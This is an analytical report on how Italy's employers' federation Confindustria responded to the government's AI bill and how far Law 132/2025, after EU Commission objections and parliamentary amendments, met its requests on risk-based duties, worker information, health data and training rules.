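# Confindustria's position on Italy's AI bill, and how far Law 132/2025 followed it

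## Confindustria, the government's bill and the EU AI Act

Law 132/2025 is Italy's first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence (AI). It began as Bill 1146, which the government sent to the Senate in May 2024, as the European Union was completing its AI regulation, the EU AI Act. Confindustria, Italy's main federation of private employers, commented on the bill in writing, first in the Senate and then in the Chamber of Deputies. It complained mainly that the bill departed from the EU's practice of basing duties on risk and could impose obligations on Italian firms that the EU does not. How far that complaint changed the law is hard to establish, partly because the government had promised from the start not to add to the EU's rules.

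### Who Confindustria speaks for

Confindustria describes itself as the main association of manufacturing and service firms in Italy. It counts 151,731 member companies with 5,390,110 employees, or about 36 per company, and puts their contribution to GDP at 34%. Membership is voluntary. The federation works through 67 local and 82 sector associations (Confindustria, 2025). The two sector associations that matter for AI are Anitec-Assinform, which represents information technology companies, and AssoSoftware, which represents software producers.

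Confindustria is the largest shareholder of the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*. It has had an office in Brussels since 1958 and belongs to BusinessEurope, the confederation of European employers' federations. Confindustria argues that the EU, not Italy, should make the rules on AI, and it lobbies at both levels.

Confindustria's position on AI predates the bill. On 1 February 2024 it testified to a Chamber of Deputies committee's inquiry into what AI meant for Italian industry. Its representative presented the point of view of "the companies that will use artificial intelligence" and left the technical analysis to the trade associations that the committee had already heard (*Audizione nell'ambito dell'indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale*, 2024).

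Only 5% of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, below the European average. The figure comes from the national statistics office, and the government quoted it in its impact analysis of the bill, a supplement to the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). Among manufacturers that used AI, 52% used it to automate workflows or support decisions. Firms like these mostly buy AI from others, and they want to know what they may do with it and what paperwork it requires.

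At the hearing, Confindustria accepted that balanced rules build trust in AI and limit abuse, but thought regulators in Brussels and Rome had concentrated on rules and principles. It wanted the debate to turn to adoption. It asked Parliament not to over-regulate, arguing that a rigid and complex framework would hold back the development of AI products and soon be out of date. It preferred rules for specific uses to rules for AI as such. A rule of this kind could cover software that ranks job applicants, for example. Confindustria also wanted conditions in which Italian small firms and start-ups could grow.

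Confindustria also complained that the government's committee for updating the national AI strategy had no members from industry. It called for heavy investment in digital skills and retraining, and wanted a common approach, at least across Europe, to who owns what an AI system produces.

Few members of Parliament would have opposed most of this. The hearing text does not mention the AI Act by name, although EU negotiators had agreed on its content in December 2023, nor does it object to a national law. It is more a baseline than a list of demands. For instance, a later clause in favour of small firms would fit what Confindustria said in February 2024, but that alone would be weak evidence that Confindustria was responsible for it.

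### What the EU AI Act had already settled

The AI Act mostly regulates AI by how it is used. The government's analysis for the Senato della Repubblica lists the Act's four categories of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The duties on those who develop or use a system increase with its risk.

The EU bans uses in the top category outright. For example, an employer may not use software that infers employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Hiring is the standard example of high risk. A company that sells software for filtering job applications must test it, document it and manage its risks before putting it on the market. Limited risk covers cases where the main danger is that people do not know what they are dealing with, so customers must be told that a customer-service chatbot is a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry few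 or no duties.

One manufacturer may use all three lawful kinds of AI at once. Under the AI Act's risk-based approach, its duties depend mainly on what it uses AI for, and much less on its size or sector.

Duties also depend on a firm's role. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Most of the firms Confindustria spoke for in February 2024 would be deployers. Deployers have lighter duties than providers, but an employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool, for example, must still assign competent people to oversee it. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as chatbots, because nobody can assign them to a single use in advance. The duties take effect in stages.

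The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in member states. A directive would instead set a goal and leave each state to write its own law to reach it. A company in Brescia has to follow the AI Act even if the Italian Parliament never passes a law on AI. In the government's words, the regulation requires neither implementation nor transposition, though national law does have to adapt to it.

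Two limits on national law follow. The first is that member states may not duplicate a regulation's provisions in national law and so hide their EU origin. The Senate's committee on EU affairs noted this in November 2024, citing two judgments of the EU Court of Justice, *Variola* and *Amsterdam Bulb*, in an opinion printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The Court of Justice has the last word on what an EU rule means, but national judges might interpret a slightly reworded national copy on its own terms.

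Member states are also limited in what they can add to the AI Act. According to its first recital, they may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the regulation expressly authorises it. If each country could add its own conditions, a firm selling the same hiring tool in Milan and Lyon would have to follow two sets of rules, and there would be no single market in AI in practice.

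That still leaves Italy some room. Every member state has to choose the authorities that enforce the AI Act and organise its penalties. Court procedure, school curricula and public investment remain largely national matters. Employment is more awkward for Confindustria, because Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows member states to keep or adopt rules that protect workers better when employers use AI. A national duty on employers can therefore be lawful even if the AI Act does not contain it. Employers' federations usually question the wisdom of such duties by calling them "gold-plating", which means adding national requirements on top of EU ones.

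In a text accompanying the bill, the government claimed to have stayed within these limits. It said it had followed a "zero option" on matters that the AI Act covers, adding no rules that would overlap with the EU's. In other areas, such as the courts, public administration and health care, it said it had chosen a level of regulation that kept burdens down. Confindustria later complained, in effect, that the bill did not match this description.

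### The bill as introduced

The government held no public consultation on the bill. The Department for Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, began drafting it with help from a committee of experts on the national AI strategy. The prime minister's office then completed the draft with the ministries concerned, after hearing from the European Commission's digital department. Industry may well have made its views known informally, but the parliamentary committees offered the first formal chance to comment on the text. By the government's count, members of Parliament had already tabled 14 other bills on various aspects of AI.

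Bill 1146 had 26 articles in six chapters.

| Chapter | Articles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1–6 | Purposes, definitions and general principles; personal data; economic development; national security |
| II | 7–16 | Rules by sector, including health, work, the professions, public administration and the courts |
| III | 17–22 | National AI strategy, national authorities, investment and two delegations to the government |
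| IV | 23–24 | Labels for AI-generated content; copyright |
| V | 25 | Criminal law, including a new offence for harmful deepfakes |
| VI | 26 | No new costs for the public finances, with one small exception |

The articles vary widely in how specific their requirements for companies are. Some state general principles. Article 3, for example, requires anyone who develops or uses AI to respect transparency, proportionality, security and non-discrimination. A company could accept these principles and still not know what steps to take.

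The sector rules are more definite. Article 10 requires an employer to tell workers when it uses AI, in the cases and manner set out in a 1997 decree. Article 18, which covers institutions, names the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) as the national AI authorities. AgID promotes AI and accredits the bodies that check whether systems comply with the rules, while ACN supervises, inspects and imposes penalties.

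There is little new money. Article 21 allows up to €1 billion of investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecommunications, but the money comes from an existing venture capital fund. The last chapter makes an exception for AI projects at the foreign ministry, which get €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026.

### How a delegation becomes a legislative decree

The remaining kind of provision, the delegation, leaves the detail to a later legislative decree, which the government issues and which has the same force as a law. Article 76 of the Italian Constitution allows Parliament to hand law-making to the government in this way only on a defined subject, for a limited time and with guiding principles.

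Article 22 of the bill gave the government power to legislate for two purposes, in each case within twelve months of the law's entry into force. The first was to adapt Italian law to the AI Act, after obtaining the opinions of the relevant parliamentary committees and the data protection authority. The second was to regulate the use of AI for unlawful purposes, and for this the bill set out the procedure. The prime minister and the justice minister would propose a draft decree, in agreement with the interior minister, and send it to both houses, whose committees would have sixty days to give an opinion. After that, the government could issue the decree even if no opinion had arrived. If the sixty days ended shortly before the twelve-month deadline, or after it, the government would have another sixty days to act.

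Neither house votes on the decree itself. Parliament controls it mostly through the principles it sets at the start, which can be very broad. One of them called for new crimes, punishable even when the offender was only negligent, for failing to adopt safety measures in the production, circulation or professional use of AI systems. A company reading that in 2024 could see that it might face criminal liability, but not for what. For a business federation, a delegation therefore carries the risk that the duties will be heavier than the law suggested, but also offers a second chance to have officials soften them in the drafting. The government used its delegations in two decrees of autumn 2026.

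### The passage through Parliament

Italy's cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024, on a proposal from Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio, and asked Parliament to schedule it quickly (Consiglio dei ministri, 2024). The bill reached the Senate on 20 May, one day before the AI Act received its final approval. The AI Act did not yet have a number, so the bill's original text referred to it as the regulation that the European Parliament had adopted on 13 March 2024.

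Two Senate committees examined the bill jointly, and the Senate passed an amended version on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies, where it became Bill 2316, approved it on 25 June 2025 with 136 votes in favour, 94 against and 5 abstentions, according to the Partito Democratico's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The Partito Democratico, an opposition party, voted against it. The party objected that the bill provided too little money and no protection for workers, nearly the opposite of what an employer would object to.

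The bill went back to the Senate because the Chamber had changed it and both houses must approve the same text. The Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025) records the presiding officer reminding senators that they could debate only the Chamber's changes before voting on the whole bill. The Senate gave final approval on 17 September 2025, and Law 132/2025 came into force on 10 October. Each house had one full opportunity to rewrite the bill, and Confindustria filed a written submission during each, in September 2024 and May 2025.

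## What Confindustria asked of the Senate in 2024

Confindustria's first submission on Bill 1146 supported most of the bill. The positions below come from Confindustria's *DdL Artificial Intelligence* (19 September 2024), a three-paragraph summary of the submission. The full submission may have gone further, for example by proposing amendments.

Confindustria saw no great problem with the bill's general principles, as long as the supervisory authorities did not interpret them too restrictively. It also welcomed the bill's reference to high-quality data, which companies need to build AI systems that work well.

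Confindustria's main criticism was that the bill departed from the AI Act's method of sorting AI by risk and use. It thought this could make some duties disproportionate, particularly in health and at work, where rules might be "excessively restrictive" for systems that pose little or no risk by the AI Act's criteria. The summary contains no examples or alternative text, but the criticism clearly implies that a duty should apply only where there is a risk under the AI Act, or should at least get lighter as the risk falls.

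In September 2024 Confindustria wrote only that some obligations could be too strict if they applied to low-risk systems. It was less cautious the following year, when its submission to the Chamber, *DdL Artificial Intelligence* (2025), explicitly warned of "additional regulatory burdens", though that warning concerned a different provision, on the training of AI systems.

The Senate's constitutional affairs committee had already taken a more relaxed view, accepting on 2 July 2024 the government's claim that the bill did not overlap with the AI Act, according to the Senato della Repubblica. Both sides could be right, since a bill can avoid overlapping with the AI Act and still impose obligations on companies for software that the Act does not regulate.

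It is unclear whether anyone from Confindustria also spoke to the senators. Confindustria files the paper on its website under parliamentary hearings, but it gives its 2025 submission the same label and may use it for any paper it sends to a committee. The Senate committees did hold informal hearings. Confprofessioni (2024), a federation of self-employed professionals, published the text for its president's hearing on 26 September, while ANCE, the builders' association, took part by sending a document. An appearance would have been routine for Confindustria, whose *Relazione Attività 2024/2025* (2025) reports hearings on more than 40 measures in a year.

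AssoSoftware's *DdL Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), an unsigned note dated 27 June on the website of the software producers' association, gives more detail than Confindustria's September summary. Allowing for translation, several sentences in the summary match the note almost word for word, including those on the general principles, on data and on the AI Act's risk categories. Confindustria may have written the note for its members, or borrowed from it, or both texts may come from a common draft. In any of these cases, the note is a good guide to Confindustria's thinking, though the submission may not have repeated every point.

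Confindustria had sharpened its argument on proportionality by September. The June text said only that departing from the risk categories might affect how proportionate some obligations were. The September text added references to health and work, and to systems with little or no risk.

### The duty to inform workers

The note on AssoSoftware's site interpreted Article 10 as requiring employers to tell workers about AI in general, and pointed out that the AI Act requires this only for high-risk systems.

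Confindustria presumably had in mind cases like that of a company that gives its office staff an AI spelling checker and uses another AI program to rank job applicants. Under the AI Act, the spelling checker is a minimal-risk system, so the company doesn't have to tell anyone about it. The ranking program is high-risk, so the company has to inform the people it affects. If Article 10 covers all AI, the company must disclose both, despite the difference in risk.

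But the June author left out a qualification in Article 10. Employers must inform workers in the cases and manner laid down in Article 1-bis of Legislative Decree 152/1997, which already requires them to disclose certain automated systems. CGIL's *Disegno di Legge 1146*, a July 2024 paper by Italy's largest trade union confederation, describes Article 1-bis as covering decision-making and monitoring systems that are fully automated. A spelling checker does not make decisions about workers or monitor them, so if "cases" has its ordinary meaning, the company would not have to mention it.

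The table compares the rules on informing people about three systems. It divides the ranking tool in two, because a program that a recruiter consults before choosing is arguably not fully automated.

| System | AI Act | Decree 152/1997 | Article 10, if limited to the decree's cases | Article 10, if it covers all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | No duty | No duty | No duty | Must inform |
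| Program ranks applicants, recruiter decides | Must inform | Unclear | Unclear | Must inform |
| Program ranks and rejects applicants by itself | Must inform | Must inform | Must inform | Must inform |

Article 10 requires more than the AI Act only for the spelling checker, and only on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, it mostly repeats a duty Italian employers already had, so Confindustria's complaint is much weaker here. The narrow reading also fits the text better, because the broad one makes the reference to the decree's "cases" pointless.

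Still, a company's lawyer could not have been certain how broad the duty was. CGIL, which wanted stronger duties, also noticed that Article 10 relies on both the AI Act and the 1997 decree, which cover different technologies. Article 1 requires courts to interpret the law in line with EU law, but this would have helped little, because the AI Act lets member states give workers more protection than it does, so the broad duty would also comply. Confindustria had a stronger case that the drafting was unclear than that it definitely imposed a new burden.

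Under the broad duty, a single notice about a spelling checker takes almost no effort, but a firm with a few dozen employees would have to keep a list of its AI tools and revise it. AI is now part of email filters, search tools and a lot of other office software, and suppliers add more with each update. If the duty depends on risk instead, the employer has to classify its own software first, and workers cannot dispute the classification of a system they have never heard of. That is a reasonable argument for a short general notice, though hardly for the detailed information that a hiring tool calls for.

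Confindustria's argument is stronger for another part of Article 10, which requires AI at work to be reliable, transparent and secure. This standard applies to the spelling checker as much as to the ranking tool, and the 1997 decree does not narrow it. The standard also doesn't specify what the company must do. CGIL complained that these guarantees were generic and left their definition to other laws. Their effect would depend on how strictly the authorities and courts applied them, which was the only reservation Confindustria had expressed about the general principles.

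The same reasoning applies to health, which Confindustria named along with work. Software that books hospital appointments poses far less risk than software that reads scans, but a rule that refers simply to AI in health care would cover both.

### What the union and the small firms wanted

CGIL considered the duty to inform useful but insufficient. It wanted employers to introduce AI only after discussing it with the unions. It objected that Article 10 did not mention informing unions or workers' representatives, although Article 1-bis of the 1997 decree does. It also wanted the bill to make clear that people supervise any AI that organises work. CGIL thought one paragraph, as drafted, seemed to hand the management of the employment relationship to the AI itself.

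CGIL's best evidence was that judges in Bologna, Palermo and Turin had found that the algorithms organising food deliveries discriminated against riders who had joined strikes. CGIL therefore wanted the freedom to join a union added to the rights that Article 10 protects. The cases show that software can harm workers in ways they may not notice. But a system that allocates work according to how riders behave is high-risk under the AI Act, so Confindustria could accept all of CGIL's conclusions from these cases and still question the need for a notice about software that isn't high-risk, such as a spelling checker.

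Confindustria and CGIL disagreed more about who should have a say than about which software is dangerous. CGIL wanted a forum where unions and employers could negotiate over working hours, training and industrial policy, in addition to the observatory on AI at work that the bill set up at the labour ministry. The AI Act's risk categories do not determine whether an employer should have to negotiate before introducing a system.

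Confartigianato, which represents artisans and small businesses, took a different position from Confindustria. In its *Documento di osservazioni e proposte* (2024), dated 4 July, it supported the bill's human-centred approach to work, provided the rules were not too rigid for very small firms. It did not complain that the bill had departed from the AI Act's risk categories.

Confartigianato's examples nevertheless support setting rules by use, which is most of what Confindustria meant by a risk-based approach. Confartigianato argued that people must be able to understand how a system reached its result when the result directly affects someone's life, as with a program that screens thousands of CVs or assesses a loan application. In other uses, accuracy or speed may matter more, as with a car's anti-collision system, which must brake without waiting for the driver's permission. Confartigianato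 concluded that legislators should be careful about imposing uniform requirements, and it thought the bill treated all AI as if it were generative AI.

The bill defined an AI model as one that identifies recurring patterns in data. Confartigianato proposed including models that follow predefined rules, which would have widened the law to cover more software, including older systems that do not learn from data. The constitutional affairs committee instead suggested aligning the definition with the AI Act's, according to the Senato della Repubblica. That would have suited Confindustria better, since companies would not have had to check two definitions.

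### Health data, the two agencies and the billion-euro fund

The most concrete request in the June note on AssoSoftware's site was about health data. The bill declared research on AI for health care to be of significant public interest, which made it easier to use patients' data to build databases and models. Researchers could also reuse data without direct identifiers, provided they informed patients. Ethics committees had to approve the work, and researchers had to notify the data protection authority. But these rules applied only to public bodies and private non-profit organisations. A university hospital could use them to train a model that finds tumours on scans, for example, while a pharmaceutical company could not. The note called for this to change because of the private sector's role in medical research.

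There is direct evidence of Confindustria's request on health data. Confindustria reported that it had paid particular attention to the issue in the AI bill and had supported giving for-profit firms access. CGIL objected even to private non-profit organisations having access on the same terms as public ones. It feared that commercial interests would decide which research got done, even if the data were anonymous. This dispute has little to do with the AI Act's risk categories. Confindustria was asking Parliament for a permission that firms lacked, rather than for relief from a duty.

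Confindustria was milder on the division of powers between AgID and ACN. In June, it did not oppose the choice of the two agencies, but wanted to avoid overlaps that would confuse Italian developers, who have to assess risks and hand over documentation under the AI Act. The constitutional affairs committee made a related suggestion, that the bill should specify how the committee coordinating the two agencies would work.

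CGIL had a more fundamental objection. It argued that neither agency was independent, because both answer to the government, and that a body promoting the AI industry should not also police it. It preferred a separate authority, modelled on the data protection authority. Neither the June note nor Confindustria's September summary lists independence as a concern. Confindustria worked with both agencies in the year to May 2025, with AgID on AI policy and test environments, and with ACN on more than 30 meetings to explain new cybersecurity duties to companies.

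Nobody was entirely satisfied with the fund of up to €1 billion. The June paper warned that spreading the money across AI and other technologies might leave small firms and start-ups unable to reach the size they needed. CGIL considered the public money insufficient and likely to favour large companies, often multinationals from outside the EU. It added that earlier unconditional subsidies to industry had created few jobs. Confartigianato asked for a dedicated fund to bring companies and research centres together, and for subsidies with annual calls.

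The June note also criticised the duty to label AI-generated content. The bill required a visible mark on content that presents as real "data, facts and information that are not", with an exception for work that is obviously creative, satirical, artistic or fictional. The note argued that this was too broad. A furniture maker that advertises a real sofa in an AI-generated living room, for instance, could not easily tell whether the room is a false fact or a creative setting. The note also objected to the timing, because Italian firms would have to follow national rules before the EU had turned the AI Act's general principles on labelling into detailed obligations. CGIL, by contrast, wanted more watermarking, because some programs can already disguise AI-written text from detectors.

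On a first reading, the June author judged that the bill's criminal provisions were not particularly relevant to industry. That seems to underestimate them, because the new crimes that the government was to create under Article 22 could affect any company that uses AI in its work. CGIL considered the bill's delegation to the government too broad in general. In November 2024 the Senate's justice committee suggested removing the criminal delegation from the bill so that it could examine the matter separately.

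## What Parliament changed and what the final law kept

Like Confindustria, the European Commission thought that Bill 1146 went further than the AI Act. On 4 November 2024, about six weeks after Confindustria's first submission, the Commission sent Italy a "detailed opinion" that raised several similar objections.

### The Commission's detailed opinion

The Commission acted under Directive 2015/1535, which aims to stop national technical rules from dividing the single market. A government that drafts such a rule must notify the Commission and wait at least three months before adopting it. In *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, a legal commentary from the University of Milan, Burelli (2025) assumes that Italy notified the Commission of the bill in the summer of 2024 and so could not adopt it before about December.

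If the Commission doubts that a draft complies with EU law, it issues a detailed opinion, which lengthens the wait before the draft can be passed and requires the government to say how it will respond. The opinion is not a judgment, so Parliament could have passed the bill unchanged once the wait was over. But the Commission could then have started infringement proceedings, which can end in the EU Court of Justice. Burelli thought such proceedings were likely if the disputed provisions stayed.

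According to Burelli, the opinion concerned two provisions. Article 5(1)(d) steered public bodies towards AI suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italian data centres, which would put a supplier with equally secure servers in Lyon at a disadvantage. Article 23, the labelling duty, would have required broadcasters to show the letters "IA" (Italian for AI) or make an audio announcement at the start and end of the content and after every advertising break. The Commission considered that this duty overlapped with and went beyond Article 50 of the AI Act, which already covers the marking of AI-generated content.

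The Italian Senate's EU affairs committee summarised the same Commission opinion and listed many more points. Burelli explains that some parts of the bill, such as its definitions, were not technical rules under the directive, so the Commission probably objected formally to two articles and only commented on the others.

One of these comments is very close to Confindustria's argument about risk. The bill allowed lawyers, accountants and other professionals to use AI only for support tasks, and the Commission asked Italy to remove any such restriction on systems that are not high-risk. The Commission also thought that patients should be told only that AI is in use, and that a duty to explain the AI's benefits and decision-making logic went beyond the AI Act. The committee's list does not mention Article 10, on employment, which was one of Confindustria's two main examples.

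On 20 November the EU affairs committee suggested a more precise definition of Article 10's duty to inform workers, to avoid needless compliance work. It also suggested involving industry in the observatory on AI at work. A week later it cleared all the pending amendments, on the assumption that Parliament would respect the Commission's opinion.

### What the Senate changed

The two committees in charge of the bill resumed work on 11 March 2025 and finished on 19 March. According to the minutes in the Senato della Repubblica's *9ª Seduta* (2025), their rapporteurs, the senators steering the bill, tabled amendments that followed much of the Commission's list. One required courts to interpret the law in line with the AI Act instead of EU law in general. Another replaced the bill's definitions of AI systems and models with references to the AI Act's. A third limited the patient's right to being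 told that AI is in use.

The Commission got less of what it wanted on the professions. The rapporteurs first proposed deleting the word "exclusively", then reworded the sentence at the government's suggestion, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *11ª Seduta (antimeridiana)* (2025). Under the new version, the use of AI in the professions is "aimed solely" at support tasks. This is softer than a prohibition, but it still applies to low-risk software.

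The committees deleted the labelling article. They kept the preference for Italian data centres, but public bodies now "may" favour suppliers that use them, and the data concerned are "strategic" instead of "critical". They also added that the backup facilities should be in Italy, which does little to address the Commission's concern about free movement.

 

The no-new-obligations clause entered the bill through two opposition amendments to Article 3, one from the Partito Democratico and the other from Italia Viva, a small centrist party. The rapporteur Minasi, from the governing League, proposed new wording for both, and senators Lorenzo Basso and Silvia Fregolent accepted it for their parties. The committees approved the now identical texts on 18 March with the government's support. The minutes do not show whether the clause was in the original amendments or was added in Minasi's rewording.

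The same amendments narrowed the general principles in Article 3 by adding "general-purpose" after "models". A manufacturer that trains a small model to spot cracked tiles therefore no longer has to follow those principles as a model developer. It may still have to follow them as a system developer, because it is unclear in the Italian sentence whether "general-purpose" also describes systems.

On 11 March a League amendment extended the health-data research rules only to a category of recognised research hospitals. The version published the next day added private health-sector companies, provided they work on projects with public bodies, non-profit organisations or those hospitals. Senators from Forza Italia and Brothers of Italy, the other main governing parties, backed an identical text, and the committees approved both. A pharmaceutical company can therefore use the rules to develop a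 tumour-detection model with a university hospital, but not alone.

The committees also wrote the authorities' formal roles under the AI Act into the bill instead of leaving them to a later decree. AgID became the notifying authority, and ACN became the market surveillance authority and Italy's contact point for the EU. These roles were in line with the tasks the bill already gave the two agencies. The Bank of Italy and the financial market and insurance regulators kept the surveillance role that the AI Act gives them in finance.

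Parliament also narrowed the government's power to create new crimes. Under the 2024 text, the government could have made it a crime to omit safety measures even if nobody was in danger. The new text requires a concrete danger to life, safety or state security, and the government must consider how much control the accused had over the system.

The employment article did not change. The committees rejected the amendments that came to a vote, and League and Brothers of Italy senators withdrew theirs.

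### Confindustria's second submission

The bill then moved to the Chamber, where committee work began on 16 April 2025, according to the Camera dei Deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2025). In its submission of 9 May, Confindustria judged the text closer to the AI Act and generally better than the version it had commented on in September. It welcomed companies' access to health data and the measures on scientific and digital skills.

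Anitec-Assinform, Confindustria's member association for information technology, was also pleased. It had asked for national rules that added no obligations beyond those in the AI Act, and it saw this principle reflected in Article 3(5). It warned that stricter Italian rules would hold back the adoption and development of AI.

Confindustria now objected mainly to Article 16, which the Senate had added. This article delegated to the government the job of writing comprehensive rules on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI. The government was to decide which cases needed rules, set the rights and obligations of those who train AI, and provide for compensation, injunctions and penalties. Confindustria considered the article's aims far too general. It also pointed out a possible contradiction with Article 3, since Parliament was promising no new obligations there while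 asking the government to write some under Article 16. It wanted the Chamber to delete or narrow Article 16.

The criticism was fair, because a software company could not tell from the Senate's version whether the government would regulate the training of every AI system or only a few. CGIL repeated its earlier objection to such broad delegation in its *Audizione presso le Commissioni riunite IX e X* (2025).

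Confindustria also objected to Article 4, which requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 can use AI technologies. The rule applies regardless of risk, so it covers a spelling checker as well as a companion chatbot. Another objection was that the bill did not mention legitimate interest, the ground in EU data protection law that allows a company to process personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. That ground still applies because it comes from an EU regulation, but companies wanting to train AI on personal data got no further guidance on when they can rely on it.

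Confindustria still thought the €1 billion fund covered too many technologies, and now also called it small compared with what other countries spend. It suggested directing the money to AI start-ups and small firms in niches that matter to the Italian economy.

### What the final law contains

The final text, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), keeps Article 16 but limits it. The government must regulate training without adding to the AI Act's obligations "in the areas subject to" that act. The Senate committees' version had no such limit, and Confindustria was still complaining in May, so the Chamber almost certainly added it.

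How much the limit protects companies depends on what counts as an area subject to the AI Act. For example, the Act has rules on the data used to train high-risk systems but none on the data used to train a spam filter. The government cannot add any if the spam filter still falls within an area subject to the Act, but it can if the phrase covers only matters on which the Act sets duties. Burelli's analysis of the earlier bill supports the first reading, because it treats the AI Act as a horizontal law that applies to every use of AI not expressly excluded. But Article 16 still requires the government to define obligations and penalties, so the contradiction Confindustria noticed is smaller but remains.

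Companies benefited from two other changes to the Senate committees' text. The final law drops the requirement for ethics committees to approve health research under Article 8, although researchers must still notify the data protection authority and wait thirty days. It also drops a requirement the Senate committees had added to install AI systems for public use on servers in Italy.

The table follows Confindustria's requests, including those in the June 2024 note on AssoSoftware's site. Article numbers are those of the final law.

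| Request | 2024 bill | Senate committees' text, March 2025 | Law 132/2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI Act's risk-based approach | Own definitions; sector rules regardless of risk | AI Act definitions; no-new-obligations clause; most sector rules kept | Arts. 2, 3(5), 7, 11 and 13: largely the same | Partly met |
| Tie the duty to inform workers to risk | Refers to the 1997 decree | Unchanged | Art. 11(2): unchanged | Not met |
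| Lighter duties for low-risk AI in health | Patients learn of AI's use, benefits and logic | Patients learn only of its use | Art. 7(3): same as Senate | Partly met |
| Open health research data to for-profit firms | Public and non-profit bodies only | Firms included in joint projects | Art. 8(1): same as Senate | Partly met |
| Avoid overlaps between AgID and ACN | Tasks divided; formal EU roles left to a decree | Formal roles named; financial regulators added | Art. 20: same division | Partly met |
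| Narrow or delay AI content labels | Visible or audible label | Article deleted | No labelling article | Met |
| Concentrate the €1 billion fund | Several technologies | Several technologies | Art. 23: several technologies | Not met |
| Delete or narrow the training delegation (2025) | No such article | Broad delegation | Art. 16: no extra duties in areas under the AI Act | Partly met |
| Change the rule on parental consent (2025) | Consent required under 14 | Unchanged | Art. 4(4): consent also covers the resulting data processing | Not met |
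| Recognise legitimate interest (2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not met |

Removing the labelling article mattered more than naming the authorities because it spared companies a definite duty. Naming the authorities mainly told companies whom to deal with, and the committee that coordinates AgID and ACN still has no procedure for settling disagreements.

### What Article 3(5) can and cannot do

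Article 3(5) provides that the law creates no new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. It helps companies most where another provision is vague. If an employee claims that Article 11 required the employer to disclose an AI spelling checker, the employer can answer that the AI Act contains no such duty and that Article 3(5) rules out interpreting Article 11 to create one. The same answer works against a very demanding interpretation of the rule that AI at work must be secure, reliable and transparent, but not against the duties in the 1997 decree, which existed before this law.

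Article 3(5) has less force against a duty that the law states plainly. Article 13 requires professionals to tell clients which AI systems they use, so an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot has to disclose it. The AI Act doesn't require this. If Article 3(5) prevailed, the disclosure duty would have almost no effect, which Parliament can hardly have intended. A court would more likely treat Article 13 as an exception, or as a rule about professional relationships that Article 3(5) doesn't cover. It could reason similarly about parental consent. The Camera dei Deputati's Committee for Legislation, which reviews the quality of bills, discussed Article 3(5) under the heading of simplicity and clarity.

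Article 3(5) cannot bind future Parliaments either. It has the rank of an ordinary law, so a later law can impose new duties on AI without repealing it. Its effect on legislative decrees is less clear. The clause refers only to "this law", and a decree is a separate act. But a decree must respect the law that authorises it, and the Constitutional Court can strike it down if it does not. A company could therefore argue that Article 3(5) limits what the government can decree. This argument is easier to make under Article 16, which has its own limit on new obligations, than under Article 24, which covers adapting Italian law and unlawful uses of AI but has no equivalent wording.

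The AI Act offers firmer protection, because Italian courts must set aside national laws that conflict with it, even those passed after it. But this protection does not apply where the Act leaves member states free to legislate, as it does on protecting workers. So employers have the least protection from new national duties in one of the areas that worried Confindustria most.

The legal scholar Andrea Bertolini questions whether a national law should aim to add nothing, arguing that the AI Act does not cover the whole field and that labour law needs national coordination. The argument is strong for employment. A company that buys a hiring tool has to follow the AI Act, the 1997 decree and Italy's rules on monitoring workers, and the AI Act cannot set out how the Italian rules fit together. Article 11 does not do so either, since it mostly refers employers back to the decree. Better coordination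 might even have suited Confindustria, whose best argument about Article 11 was that it was unclear.

### Who caused the changes

Confindustria's satisfaction in May 2025 shows that the bill had moved closer to its position, but doesn't establish that Confindustria caused the changes. The Commission more likely caused the new definitions, the shorter duty to inform patients and the removal of the labelling article. The Senate's changes match the Commission's list, and the EU affairs committee had treated compliance with the Commission's opinion as a condition. In February 2025, before the votes, Burelli predicted that Parliament would follow the Commission on labelling. The Senate's constitutional affairs committee had also asked for the AI Act's definition of models in July 2024, before Confindustria's submission.

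It is less clear who prompted Article 3(5). The Commission had objected to particular duties, but the committee's summary does not mention a request for a general clause. Anitec-Assinform, a member of Confindustria, had asked for the principle, so employers may deserve some of the credit. But the clause came through opposition amendments, and the government gave up little by accepting it, since it had claimed from the start that it was adding nothing to the AI Act.

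The case for Confindustria's influence is stronger on health data. The Commission did not list the exclusion of companies among its objections, Confindustria had specifically asked for access, and the governing parties made the change despite CGIL's objections to commercial involvement. But pharmaceutical companies and research hospitals also had reasons to want this change, and the minutes do not record who suggested the wording.

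The timing also supports the view that Confindustria influenced Article 16. Confindustria objected on 9 May, and on 25 June the Chamber approved the bill with wording that addresses the contradiction it had identified. CGIL had also criticised the bill's delegations, but it wanted stronger duties on employers, so it is unlikely to have asked for a limit on new obligations. Confindustria or one of its associations is a more plausible source, although other business groups could have made the same request.

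Confindustria's clearest failure was on employment. It had identified the employment article as a problem in 2024, and the Senate's EU affairs committee had suggested a more precise duty, but the Commission apparently did not press the point. The unions wanted to strengthen the article, but the governing majority left it unchanged.

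## What the 2026 decrees added for employers and developers

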